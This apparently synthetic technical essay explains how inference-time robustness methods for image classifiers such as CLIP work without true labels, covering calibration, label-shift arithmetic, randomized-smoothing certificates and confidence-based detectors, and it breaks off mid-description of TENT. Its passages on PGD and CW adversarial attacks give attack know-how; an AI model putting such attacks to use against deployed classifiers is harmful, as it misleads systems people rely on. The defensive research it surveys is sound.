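# Robustness without labels: what inference-time methods use in place of the true answer

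## Where true labels exist and what a deployed model has instead

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "ship" or "truck" for a photograph, or "benign" or "malignant" for a skin lesion. The *true label* of an input is its correct class, which depends on the world or a competent annotator's judgment, not on the model. Engineers train a classifier on examples with known labels, then use it on inputs whose labels are unknown. *Inference time*, also called test time, is when the trained model classifies a new input. Inference-time robustness methods try to keep the model's answers correct even if the input has been tampered with or looks unlike anything in the training data. Because the true label isn't available at inference time, these methods use a *label-free signal*, a quantity that depends only on the input and the model and stands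 in for correctness.

### One classifier from training to use

For example, one of the networks Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) studied in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* was a 152-layer network for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 1.3 million photographs for the training stage, 25,000 for validation and 25,000 for testing.

Each training photograph $x$ comes with its true label $y$, which the training program uses at every step. The network turns $x$ into one raw score per class (a logit), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p$ that add up to one. The usual loss is $-\log p_y$, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. Without $y$, the program cannot compute this loss or the gradient it uses to change the weights.

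The next stage is calibration. A network is well calibrated if, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. Modern networks tend to be overconfident. Temperature scaling, the remedy that worked best for Guo and colleagues, divides all the logits by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax, using the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on the validation photographs. For the 152-layer network, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.48 to 1.86 percentage points. The largest logit remains the largest after the division, so the predicted class doesn't change. Choosing $T$ requires true labels, although they set only this one number, far fewer than in training.

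In testing, the network receives only the 25,000 test photographs. The experimenter keeps the labels, compares them with the network's predictions and reports the share that match.

Once the classifier is in use, nobody has the true labels. If they were available, there would be no reason to run the classifier. Without them, its owner can't correct individual answers or count the errors. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) defines the error rate that a radar operator would like to know, then notes that it can't be computed directly because the true label of an echo is generally unobservable in deployment. Hospitals have the same problem. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe a model for magnetic resonance images that moves to a hospital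 with different scanning protocols, where there may be no expert annotations to check it against.

### What is left to compute with

Quite a lot remains. The defender has the input, and can blur it, crop it or add noise to it and run the model again. Anyone who hosts the model also has its weights, and with them the gradient of any loss that does not contain $y$. Each run produces output probabilities and, on the way to them, internal activations. One of these is the *embedding*, the vector by which the model represents the input internally. Other unlabelled inputs keep arriving and allow comparisons. (A customer who rents a model over the internet may see far less, perhaps only the final answer.)

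Developers can also save statistics from training and ship them with the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) record the mean and covariance of a model's responses to clean training images. To detect tampered images at inference time, they measure how far a new image's responses lie from that record. MOVAL, Li and colleagues' tool for estimating accuracy on unlabelled images, similarly uses parameters that its developers tune on a labelled validation set from the original setting and apply unchanged in the new one.

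"Label-free" should mean only that a deployed model lacks the label of the input it must answer now. Earlier labels shaped its weights, temperature and thresholds. No number of unlabelled inputs can make up for the missing label without some assumption about how the new data relate to the old.

Several things resemble a true label but either are not one or arrive too late to use. A *pseudo-label* is the model's own answer treated as the true label, so it adds no outside information and is wrong wherever the model is wrong.

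A delayed label is a true label that arrives some time after the model's prediction. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, mention card fraud, where confirming a fraudulent chargeback takes weeks. They also mention lending and medical screening, where labels appear only for the candidates the model accepted, so the model's own decisions determine which of its mistakes are discovered. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) classifies label latency as immediate, delayed or infinite, where infinite means the label never arrives. A delayed label can improve later versions of the model, but it arrives too late to help with the original prediction.

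A unit test is one kind of external check. It runs code that a language model has written and compares the result with a known value. Code can pass and still fail on a case that the test leaves out, so a pass is weaker evidence of correctness than a true label. But a unit test can contradict the model's output, which a pseudo-label never does.

### Two threats and two measures

Guo and colleagues assume that their training, validation and test photographs all come from one distribution, but nothing guarantees that the data a model receives in use will come from it too. *Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can come from a new scanner, worse weather or a different patient population. Li and colleagues focus on shifts in how people acquire the data, and they stress that models fail silently under these shifts. The classifier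 keeps producing answers, and an owner without labels sees nothing wrong.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model err. The definition needs a limit on the alteration, because otherwise replacing the whole image with a different one would count. For images, the limit is usually a small number $\varepsilon$, the most that each pixel value may change. With $\varepsilon = 1/255$, each value may move by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person will not notice.

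The two threats put different demands on a label-free signal. A change of scanner does not depend on which signal the defender uses. An attacker, however, searches for the worst input within the limit, and can take the signal into account if they know about it.

Researchers measure accuracy on both unaltered test inputs (*clean accuracy*) and attacked ones (*robust accuracy*). Robust accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the attack, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. For this reason, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks. The leaderboard also ranks models on common image corruptions, which are closer to ordinary distribution shift. Clean and robust accuracy both require true labels, so researchers can measure them in tests but not on a deployed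 system.

A defence can raise robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares ordinary models with all 186 RobustBench models produced by adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples together with their true labels. All 186 have lower clean accuracy than the ordinary models in the comparison. Even models in the top ten for robustness trail the best ordinary model by 6 to 21 percentage points, depending on the category. This loss of clean accuracy is a large part of the appeal of methods that act only at inference time.

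### CLIP, and an attack that uses the true label

Many of those methods defend CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two parts, an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which map images and texts to vectors in one shared space. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowered it for mismatched pairs. To turn CLIP into a classifier, the user writes each class name into a short sentence $t_i$, such as "a photo of a ship", and computes

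$$s_i = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_i)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_i)\|}.$$

CLIP predicts the class with the highest $s_i$. Switching to a new list of classes requires only new sentences, not retraining, which is why this is called zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an earlier standard network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on.

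CLIP is also very vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports an average clean accuracy of 61.51% across 16 datasets. Accuracy fell to 2.70% under an attack with $\varepsilon = 1/255$ and to 0.09% with $\varepsilon = 4/255$. A version adversarially trained on another dataset reached 26.54% under the smaller attack, but its clean accuracy was only 40.25%.

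The attack in these experiments was *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. PGD moves the image by many small steps, each in a direction that increases the model's loss, and after every step it pulls the image back inside the allowed limit. In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ for the pulling back,

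$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big).$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly the model with weights $\theta$ predicts the true answer $y$, and the attacker needs $y$ to make the model do worse. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, a survey of defences for CLIP and similar models, include the label in the loss when they define the standard attack, as do Xing and colleagues. Vashagh and Razavi-Far list labels among the things the attacker has access to, along with the model's outputs and gradients. In an experiment, the label comes from the test set. Assuming that the attacker knows the label is still reasonable outside the laboratory, because an attacker who picks a photograph of a stop sign knows what it shows.

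The defender could move the image back towards $y$ by running the same formula with a minus sign, but doesn't have $y$. Using the pseudo-label instead should only entrench the error after a successful attack, because the pseudo-label is then the wrong class. Xing and colleagues tried roughly this defence, adapted from an earlier method called Anti-adversary. It increases the similarity between the image and the class that already scores highest. Robust accuracy rose from 2.70% to 12.01%, which is somewhat better than this argument suggests, but about 88% of attacked images were still misclassified.

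An attacker can also manage without the true label. The model's answer to the clean image is often a good enough substitute, since if that answer is wrong, the attacker doesn't need to change the image. Xing and colleagues also describe an attack by Schlarmann and colleagues that uses no label at all and moves the image's embedding as far as possible from its original position. The asymmetry between attacker and defender is therefore partly one of timing. The attacker starts from the clean image, where the model's output is still a decent guide to the true label, while the defender sees only the altered image. In the main tests of Xing and colleagues, the defender has the advantage of secrecy, because the attacker knows the model's weights and gradients but not what the defender does at inference time.

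### Three uses of a signal

The most cautious use of a label-free signal is to *flag* an input. The defender compares the signal with a threshold and sets suspicious inputs aside, without changing the model's answer. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when the camera network's confidence is low, and a diagnosis system that passes the case to a doctor. The detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far only flags inputs. It learns from the labels "clean" and "attacked", which its developers can produce by running attacks and which don't identify what an image shows.

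A signal can also help *correct* an input by changing the image, its embedding or the final answer for that one case. Methods often flag an input as attacked before correcting it. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes an edit to CLIP that creates an internal response which stays near zero on clean images and grows large on attacked ones. The correction runs only when this response passes a threshold. Xing and colleagues likewise measure each image first and compute a full correction only for those that look attacked. Without such a check, the correction would damage clean images.

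The most ambitious use is to retrain the model on the unlabelled inputs it receives, which researchers call test-time adaptation. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) describes how the model takes in a batch of inputs and the method then updates some of the weights, usually to make the predictions more confident or to fit pseudo-labels. This can work well for a while, but small errors accumulate over a long stream of inputs and performance can deteriorate.

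A signal may be good enough for flagging but much too weak for retraining, because a misleading signal does much more harm in some uses than in others. In flagging, it wastes some of a doctor's time or lets through an error that would have happened anyway. A wrong correction spoils one answer, while a wrong update stays in the weights and affects every later input unless the method resets the model each time.

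The signals fall into four families. The first is confidence, which treats a high top probability or low *entropy* (how spread out the output probabilities are) as a sign that the answer is right. Embedding consistency measures how far the model's internal vector moves when the defender disturbs the input slightly, for instance with random noise. For trajectory stability, the defender checks whether the successive states of a single computation settle on one result as it passes through layers, solver steps or stages of filtering. Agreement applies mainly to language models. The user asks the same question several times and trusts an answer more if it keeps coming back.

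## Why unlabelled inputs cannot show whether a prediction is right

Label-free signals depend only on the input and the model, which limits what any combination of them can establish. This limit follows from a short argument about *identification*, the statistical term for whether an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would determine the value we want to know.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

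Suppose a classifier receives 100 new, unlabelled photographs and predicts "cat" for 60 and "dog" for 40. Its owner wants to know how accurate the classifier is.

We can estimate the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, from unlabelled inputs, and more inputs make the estimate more precise. But accuracy also depends on $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each true label given the input, and collecting more inputs does not show which labels belong to them.

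The second premise is that two worlds can have all the same inputs but different correct answers. In world A, the 60 photographs show cats, the 40 show dogs, and the classifier's accuracy is 100%. In world B, the 40 also show cats, and its accuracy is 60%. The photographs, the classifier and its training data are identical in both worlds.

The third premise is that a label-free rule behaves identically in both worlds, because everything it can use is identical. For example, the confidence on photograph 73 is the same in each, and its embedding moves the same distance under the same noise. The rule therefore gives the same accuracy estimate in both worlds. An estimate of 100% is 40 points too high in world B. An estimate of 80% is 20 points off in both worlds, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. Choosing the estimate at random doesn't help. A rule that sometimes outputs 100%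 and sometimes 60% does so with the same probabilities in both worlds, so its average error is still at least 20 points in one of them.

The argument also applies to single photographs. If a rule flags photograph 73 as a likely mistake, it raises a false alarm in world A, but if it doesn't flag it, it misses an error in world B.

A person who looks at a photograph and decides whether it shows a cat is supplying a true label, and the argument is about what happens before anyone does that. World B requires only a set of answers that the pixel values and the model's weights don't exclude, not cats that look like dogs to people. In other tasks, both worlds can be real. The same fever and cough may be caused by influenza one winter and a new virus the next, in which case $p(y\mid x)$ has changed but $p(x)$ need not have.

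A classifier's accuracy on labelled validation photographs is a good estimate of its accuracy on new photographs if both sets come from the same distribution. Distribution shift and adversarial attack break that assumption, so a classifier that did well in validation could still make 40 errors in 100 new photographs. The formal results therefore concern what remains unknown even when the estimator has unlimited labelled training data.

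### The formal results

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, call the training distribution the source, $p_s$, and the deployment distribution the target, $p_t$. They assume that $p_s(x,y)$ and $p_t(x)$ are known exactly, which rules out sampling error. Their Proposition 1 is that, without further assumptions, the target accuracy is identifiable if and only if $p_s(x,y)$ and $p_t(x)$ allow only one $p_t(y\mid x)$.

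One direction is easy, since anyone who knows $p_t(x)$ and $p_t(y\mid x)$ can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. For the other direction, the proof takes two classes, 0 and 1, and two candidates, $p_t(y\mid x)$ and $p'_t(y\mid x)$, that both fit the data but disagree on some inputs. It then constructs a classifier that does worse under one candidate. Where $p_t$ gives class 1 a higher probability than $p'_t$ does, the classifier outputs 0, and where $p_t$ gives it a lower probability, the classifier outputs 1. Its error under $p_t$ exceeds its error under $p'_t$ by

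$$\int \big|\,p_t(1\mid x)-p'_t(1\mid x)\,\big|\;p_t(x)\,dx ,$$

which is more than zero. In the example, worlds A and B disagree completely about 40 of the 100 photographs, so the integral is 0.40, the gap between 100% and 60%.

The proposition concerns methods that have to work for any classifier. For a single classifier, two different sets of true answers can give the same accuracy. If 10 out of 100 outputs are wrong, the accuracy is 90% whether the errors are all "cat" outputs or all "dog" outputs. A method can therefore get the accuracy right without knowing the true answers, but it can't rely on this coincidence for every classifier. Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the optimal predictor, which suggests that checking answers is generally no easier than producing them.

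They show in Corollary 1 that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift. They also propose an estimator, and acknowledge that it too must fail on some shifts.

When in doubt, a more cautious system could return a *prediction set*, a list of several plausible classes such as "cat" and "dog", instead of a single answer. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, require these sets to contain the true class for a fixed share of the inputs of every class, say 90% of cats and 90% of dogs. A rule that always returns every class meets this requirement without any labels but is useless, so the question is how small the sets can be.

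Their Proposition 2 again compares two target distributions with the same inputs and the same labelled source data. Under the first, a certain class occurs only among inputs where the model scores it as plausible. Under the second, it also occurs in a region where the model scores it as implausible. A rule that has to be reliable under both must include the class in many of its prediction sets for that region. Because the rule receives the same information in both cases, it includes the class just as often under the first distribution, where the class never occurs in that region.

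Worlds A and B show the size of the effect. World B contains 100 cats, and 90% coverage allows 10 misses, so the rule must add "cat" to the sets of at least 30 of the 40 photographs that the classifier takes for dogs. In world A, those 30 additions are all superfluous, and the average set is 0.3 classes larger than it needs to be. In general, let $m$ be the share of inputs in the disputed region, $\mu$ the share of all inputs that belong to the class elsewhere, and $\alpha$ the permitted share of misses. With $\theta = m/(m+\mu)$, the excess is at least

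$$\beta = \frac{m(\theta-\alpha)}{\theta},$$

which gives $0.4\times(0.4-0.1)/0.4 = 0.3$ here. (World B has no dogs, whereas the proof keeps every class present in both worlds, so the example is a limiting case.) The result also covers rules that use random numbers.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Both papers accept that real shifts are not arbitrary and that a sensible assumption would rule out one of the two worlds. Any assumption that leaves a single possible $p_t(y\mid x)$ makes the accuracy identifiable again. Researchers most often assume covariate shift or label shift.

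Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. A clinic that starts to see older patients is an example, provided that a patient with given measurements is as likely to be ill as before. The labelled validation cases are then still valid evidence, but they come in the wrong proportions. Weighting each case by how much more common its input has become corrects this:

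$$\text{target error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_s}\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right].$$

Calculating the weights requires only inputs, not target labels. But the formula assumes that any input seen in use could also have occurred in the source, because otherwise there are no labelled cases to weight. Adversarial examples fail this condition almost by design. An attack limited to small changes usually leaves the true label the same, but it produces images that ordinary data collection would almost never yield.

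Under *label shift*, the shares of the classes change and $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. In an influenza season, more patients have influenza, but each of them has the same kind of symptoms as before. The weight is now $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$. Nobody has observed the new class shares, but one can infer them from how often the classifier outputs each class, because its error rates within each class haven't changed. A proof in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows the bookkeeping for two classes, positive and negative, and several groups of people $a$:

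$$\text{target error} = \sum_a P(a)\big[\pi_a(1-\mathrm{TPR}_a)+(1-\pi_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}_a\big].$$

Here TPR is the share of positives that the classifier classifies as positive, and FPR is the share of negatives that it classifies as positive. Both come from labelled source data. The share of positives $\pi_a$ can be estimated from unlabelled target data, and the group sizes $P(a)$ are directly observable.

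*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) identifies the target error under covariate shift and three further assumptions, even if some source labels are missing because a selection process decided which cases got one, as happens in lending.

The objection is correct when one of these assumptions holds, because unlabelled inputs and old labels are then enough. But the two assumptions can lead to different answers from the same data.

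Suppose we test a classifier on 100 labelled validation photographs, 50 of cats and 50 of dogs. It outputs "cat" for 45 of the cats and 15 of the dogs, so 80 of its answers are right. In use, it outputs "cat" for 84 of 100 unlabelled photographs. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat all photographs with the same output as interchangeable, so $x$ has only two possible values.

| | Under covariate shift | Under label shift |
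|---|---|---|
| What carries over from validation | 75% of "cat" outputs and 87.5% of "dog" outputs are right | The classifier outputs "cat" for 90% of cats and 30% of dogs |
| What the 100 new photographs show | 65 cats, 35 dogs | 90 cats, 10 dogs |
| Right answers | 63 + 14 = 77 | 81 + 7 = 88 |

Both columns fit everything the owner has observed. A million more unlabelled photographs would make the 84% figure very precise but would not change the 11-point gap.

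Unlabelled inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. If the classifier output "cat" for 95% of a very long stream, no mixture of cats and dogs from the original distribution could explain it, since even a stream of only cats would give 90%. Unlabelled inputs can't rule out covariate shift this way, because covariate shift allows any mix of previously possible inputs. An assumption that passes the check may still be false, since the figure of 84% also fits many shifts in which both $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(x\mid y)$ change.

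Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves, one per class, whose proportions change between source and target. The new distribution of inputs is compatible with both covariate shift and label shift, and each implies its own error rate. The two error rates differ for most classifiers, which is enough for the argument. The paper's claim that they differ for every classifier is slightly too strong, because the derivation contains a sign error. The rates coincide if the source classes are equally common and the classifier's threshold lies midway between the two curves.

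Label shift also depends on a fixed list of classes. If foxes start to appear among the cats and dogs, the unlabelled photographs no longer determine the class shares, because both the number of foxes and how they appear to the model are unknown. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) calls inference here statistically infeasible without additional assumptions. Some earlier methods assume that the new class is sufficiently separate from the old ones, a condition the paper describes as difficult to enforce in practice.

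A natural next step is to assume less and let both the inputs and their relation to the answers change, within some flexible family of shifts. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, studies a method that does this. It models the ratio between the target and source distributions as

$$\frac{p_t(x,y)}{p_s(x,y)} \propto e^{\beta^\top\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\phi$ is a list of chosen features and $\beta$ a list of coefficients. Each $\beta$ implies some distribution of inputs, and the method picks the $\beta$ whose implied distribution best matches the unlabelled target inputs. But several values of $\beta$ can imply exactly the same inputs. In the extreme case, the inputs carry no information about the answers in the source, and then the class shares can change as much as they like without moving $p(x)$. A mathematical penalty on large coefficients would still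 make the program return one $\beta$. As Choi puts it, the penalty "can select one solution, but cannot supply the missing information".

In experiments, Choi compares two ways of using the fitted ratio for prediction sets, one of which also adjusts the model's predicted probabilities. On synthetic regression data that satisfied the assumptions and had inputs informative about the shift, the adjustment made the sets about 30% shorter and kept coverage near the intended level. On synthetic classification data, and on regression data whose inputs contained little information about the shift, it could substantially reduce coverage. It brought no consistent benefit on real data. Choi describes deciding when to apply the adjustment, using only source labels and target inputs, as an open problem.

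Unlabelled inputs can still help a learner choose between predictors. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) illustrates this with points in a plane. The learner knows that either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate predicts the class in both source and target, but not which one. Sometimes the labelled source data are enough, because one coordinate already predicts badly there. In other cases both coordinates predict well in the source, but the unlabelled target points lie far from all source points along one of them, so the learner can discard that one. If the two coordinates are completely symmetric, no amount of source data or unlabelled target data favours either, and the learner needs a few labels from the target. Where the unlabelled points do help, they help only because the learner knew beforehand that one of the coordinates works.

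The real shifts tested by Han and colleagues suggest that label shift, a standard assumption, cannot always be relied on to be close enough to the truth. They computed a separate threshold for each class from source labels, which is valid under label shift, and compared the result with a single shared threshold. The intended coverage was 90%. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, separate thresholds raised the coverage of the worst class from 39% to 67%, and the average prediction set grew from 2.6 to 3.6 classes. When the shift was from sketches to photographs, coverage of the worst class rose from 46% to 62%, but average coverage among the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78% and the sets nearly tripled in size. In a test of action recognition with a different sensor, overall coverage was about 50% with either method, and coverage of the worst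 class was close to zero.

The source thresholds did not indicate in advance which of these outcomes would occur. Han and colleagues note that this is consistent with their theorem but doesn't prove it. Choosing between covariate shift, label shift and a more complex shift requires knowing how the data come about, such as whether a new scanner changed the images or a new season changed the mix of patients.

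### Consistency and correctness for a single input

The discussion so far has mostly been about accuracy over many inputs, but a defender at inference time often has just one. A natural idea is to change that input slightly and check whether the model's answer stays the same. Randomised smoothing is the strongest case for this idea because it turns the check into a mathematical guarantee.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$. They add random Gaussian noise to the image, run $f$ on many noisy copies, and return the most frequent class. This defines a new, smoothed classifier:

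$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ returns the top class with probability at least $p_A$, and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Their Theorem 1 is that $g$ gives the same answer for every altered image $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

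The size $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For noise of $\sigma=0.5$ and a top-class probability of 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$ and the certified radius is about 1.16. An alteration of size 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 steps of the usual scale, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

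The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The defender doesn't know where the decision boundary of $f$ runs, so the proof assumes the worst boundary compatible with the observed $p_A$, which turns out to be a flat one at right angles to the move. After the move, the top class still has a probability of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

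and it remains the most frequent class as long as this exceeds one half. In the example, an alteration of size 1.0 can push the probability from 99% down to 63% at worst, so the answer stands. (In practice, the defender estimates $p_A$ from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a high probability that the defender chooses.)

This calculation does not use the true label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) writes the certificate as a function of the class probabilities alone, which is why smoothing works with any classifier. The theorem therefore holds even for a very inaccurate classifier. Swapping the two class names in the example, so that the classifier outputs "dog" wherever it used to output "cat", leaves every probability and the radius of 1.16 unchanged, but makes every right answer wrong. The certificate guarantees that the answer is constant within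 the radius, whether or not it is right.

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object that such a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different *output*, but papers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two descriptions agree only if the current output is right. A successful adversarial example can also have a certificate, which may then measure the distance back to the correct class. Their simplest illustration is a classifier that returns the same class for every image, with a fixed probability of 0.75. This classifier is useless, but it gets a certificate for every image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a constant classifier for much the same purpose.

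If the attacker could not have altered the image by more than 1.16, the original lies within the certified radius, and $g$ gives it the same answer. The defender then knows that the attack did not change the answer, which is right if and only if the answer to the original image was right. How useful the certificate is therefore depends on clean accuracy. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.5$, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues was right on 57% of unaltered images, and both right and certified at radius 1.0 on 37%. Calculating either figure requires labelled test images. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) also uses the true label $y$ to define certified error, counting a test image as an error if any permitted alteration makes the output differ from $y$.

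Even this benefit disappears if the attacker exceeds the radius. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) reports large but visually subtle alterations that make a certified classifier mislabel an image and issue a strong certificate for the wrong class. The certificate is still mathematically valid, because the classifier gives the same wrong label to all images near the altered one. The paper advises caution about treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.

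The true label can also change within the certified region, in which case a constant answer is wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used a model with a different kind of certificate, which limits the change to each pixel separately. For 87% of test images, it guaranteed that the model would output the original image's correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, the researchers altered digits so that people would read them as different digits. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the examples made by a program and only 12% of those made by hand.

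A limit of 0.4 is large, and much smaller limits are common for photographs. But someone has to decide which alterations leave the true label unchanged, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always respects the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. This is similar to Garg and colleagues' result on accuracy, because in both cases a perfect tool for checking the classifier would already contain the true labels.

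Software engineers have a similar problem when they test a program whose correct output nobody knows. They can use *metamorphic testing*, which checks relations that correct outputs must satisfy. For example, a program that computes sines should return the same value for $x$ and for $\pi-x$. If it returns 0.48 for one and 0.51 for the other, the tester can tell that at least one value is wrong without knowing the true sine. But matching values don't show that either is right, because a program that returns zero for every input would also pass the test.

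The same asymmetry holds for a classifier. If it outputs "cat" for an image and "dog" for a slightly noisy copy, and the noise is too weak to change what the image shows, at least one output must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which. If it outputs "cat" both times, both outputs may still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues similarly argue that the only reliable information a defender can act on is the absence of a certificate.

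Consistency can still be useful as statistical evidence. If stable answers on a labelled test set are right 95% of the time and unstable ones only 60%, a defender could reasonably trust stable answers more. But the 95% comes from labelled data, and applying it to new inputs assumes that stability and correctness are related in the same way there. An attack can reverse that relation, since the embedding of an attacked image can move less under weak noise than that of a clean one.

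## Confidence and entropy as signals

Confidence is the easiest label-free signal to obtain, because a softmax classifier produces it along with every answer. A defender can use it to flag doubtful inputs. Test-time adaptation goes further and trains the model to be more confident, and most of the problems arise from this training.

### Two measures of confidence

The *maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the probability of the class that the model outputs. Entropy also takes the other classes into account. For logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ and a temperature $T$, the formulas are

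$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},\qquad \mathrm{MSP}(x)=\max_i p_i,\qquad H(x)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i .$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\ln C$ when all $C$ classes are equally likely. This maximum is about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for two classes and 6.9 for 1,000. Two inputs can have the same MSP and different entropies. If the top class has a probability of 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 when one other class has the remaining 0.4, and 1.50 when the 0.4 is split equally among eight other classes.

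Neither formula contains the true label. Suppose a classifier with two classes and $T=1$ produces the logits (2, 0). Its MSP is 0.881 and its entropy is 0.365. Tripling the logits to (6, 0) raises the MSP to 0.998 and lowers the entropy to 0.017, but the predicted class stays the same. Tripling the logits for every input would make the classifier look more confident without changing its accuracy.

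A confidence value is hard to interpret until someone has compared it with true labels. Calibration makes this comparison and corrects the confidence to match. If labelled validation data show that answers with logits like (6, 0) are right only 88% of the time, temperature scaling with $T=3$ changes the logits to (2, 0), which gives a stated confidence of about 88%.

Calibration can fail under shift because it holds only on average, over all the validation inputs with a given confidence. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to 100 sharp and 100 blurred validation photographs, and is right on 95 of the sharp ones and 65 of the blurred ones. It is right on 160 of the 200, so it is calibrated at 0.8. Then the camera lens gets dirty and every photograph is blurred. The model still reports 0.8 but is now right 65% of the time. This is a mild case of covariate shift, since blurred photographs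 have become more common but no harder. A kind of blur absent from the validation data could widen the gap between confidence and accuracy further, and this would not be detectable from the confidence values alone.

### Confidence as a detector of attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested MSP as a baseline for their own detector of attacked images. They used three versions of CLIP's image encoder, three image datasets and five attacks. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing.

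The results ranged from 58.27% to 99.98%, and both extremes came from the CW (Carlini and Wagner) attack. The table shows the range across the three encoders for CW and PGD.

| Pictures | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0–94.0% | 65.9–73.0% |
| STL-10 | 67.4–78.2% | 58.3–74.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 89.4–99.4% | 98.8–99.98% |

In this test, CW was set to give a wrong class a lead of ten logits over the right one. An image attacked this way can produce a very confident answer, which may explain why confidence was such a weak signal on the first two datasets. It doesn't explain the result on Tiny-ImageNet, where MSP caught CW almost perfectly. A defender who had tested MSP only there would wrongly expect it to work as well on STL-10.

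Their own detector, trained separately on examples of each attack, was much steadier, ranging from 91.0% to 99.95%. But against CW on Tiny-ImageNet with one of the encoders, it reached only 91.7%, while MSP reached 99.5%. MSP is also about five times as fast, because it runs the encoder once per image and the full detector runs it four times.

### TENT, or training for confidence

TENT (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) uses entropy as a training objective. It is no longer a leading method, but most later methods modify it or are compared with it.

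TENT changes only the network's normalisation layers. A batch-normalisation layer takes each channel of internal activations, subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that it learned in training:

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]}}+\beta .$$

When a batch of $B$ unlabelled inputs arrives, TENT replaces the mean and variance stored from training with those of the batch. It runs the network and computes the average entropy of the predictions,

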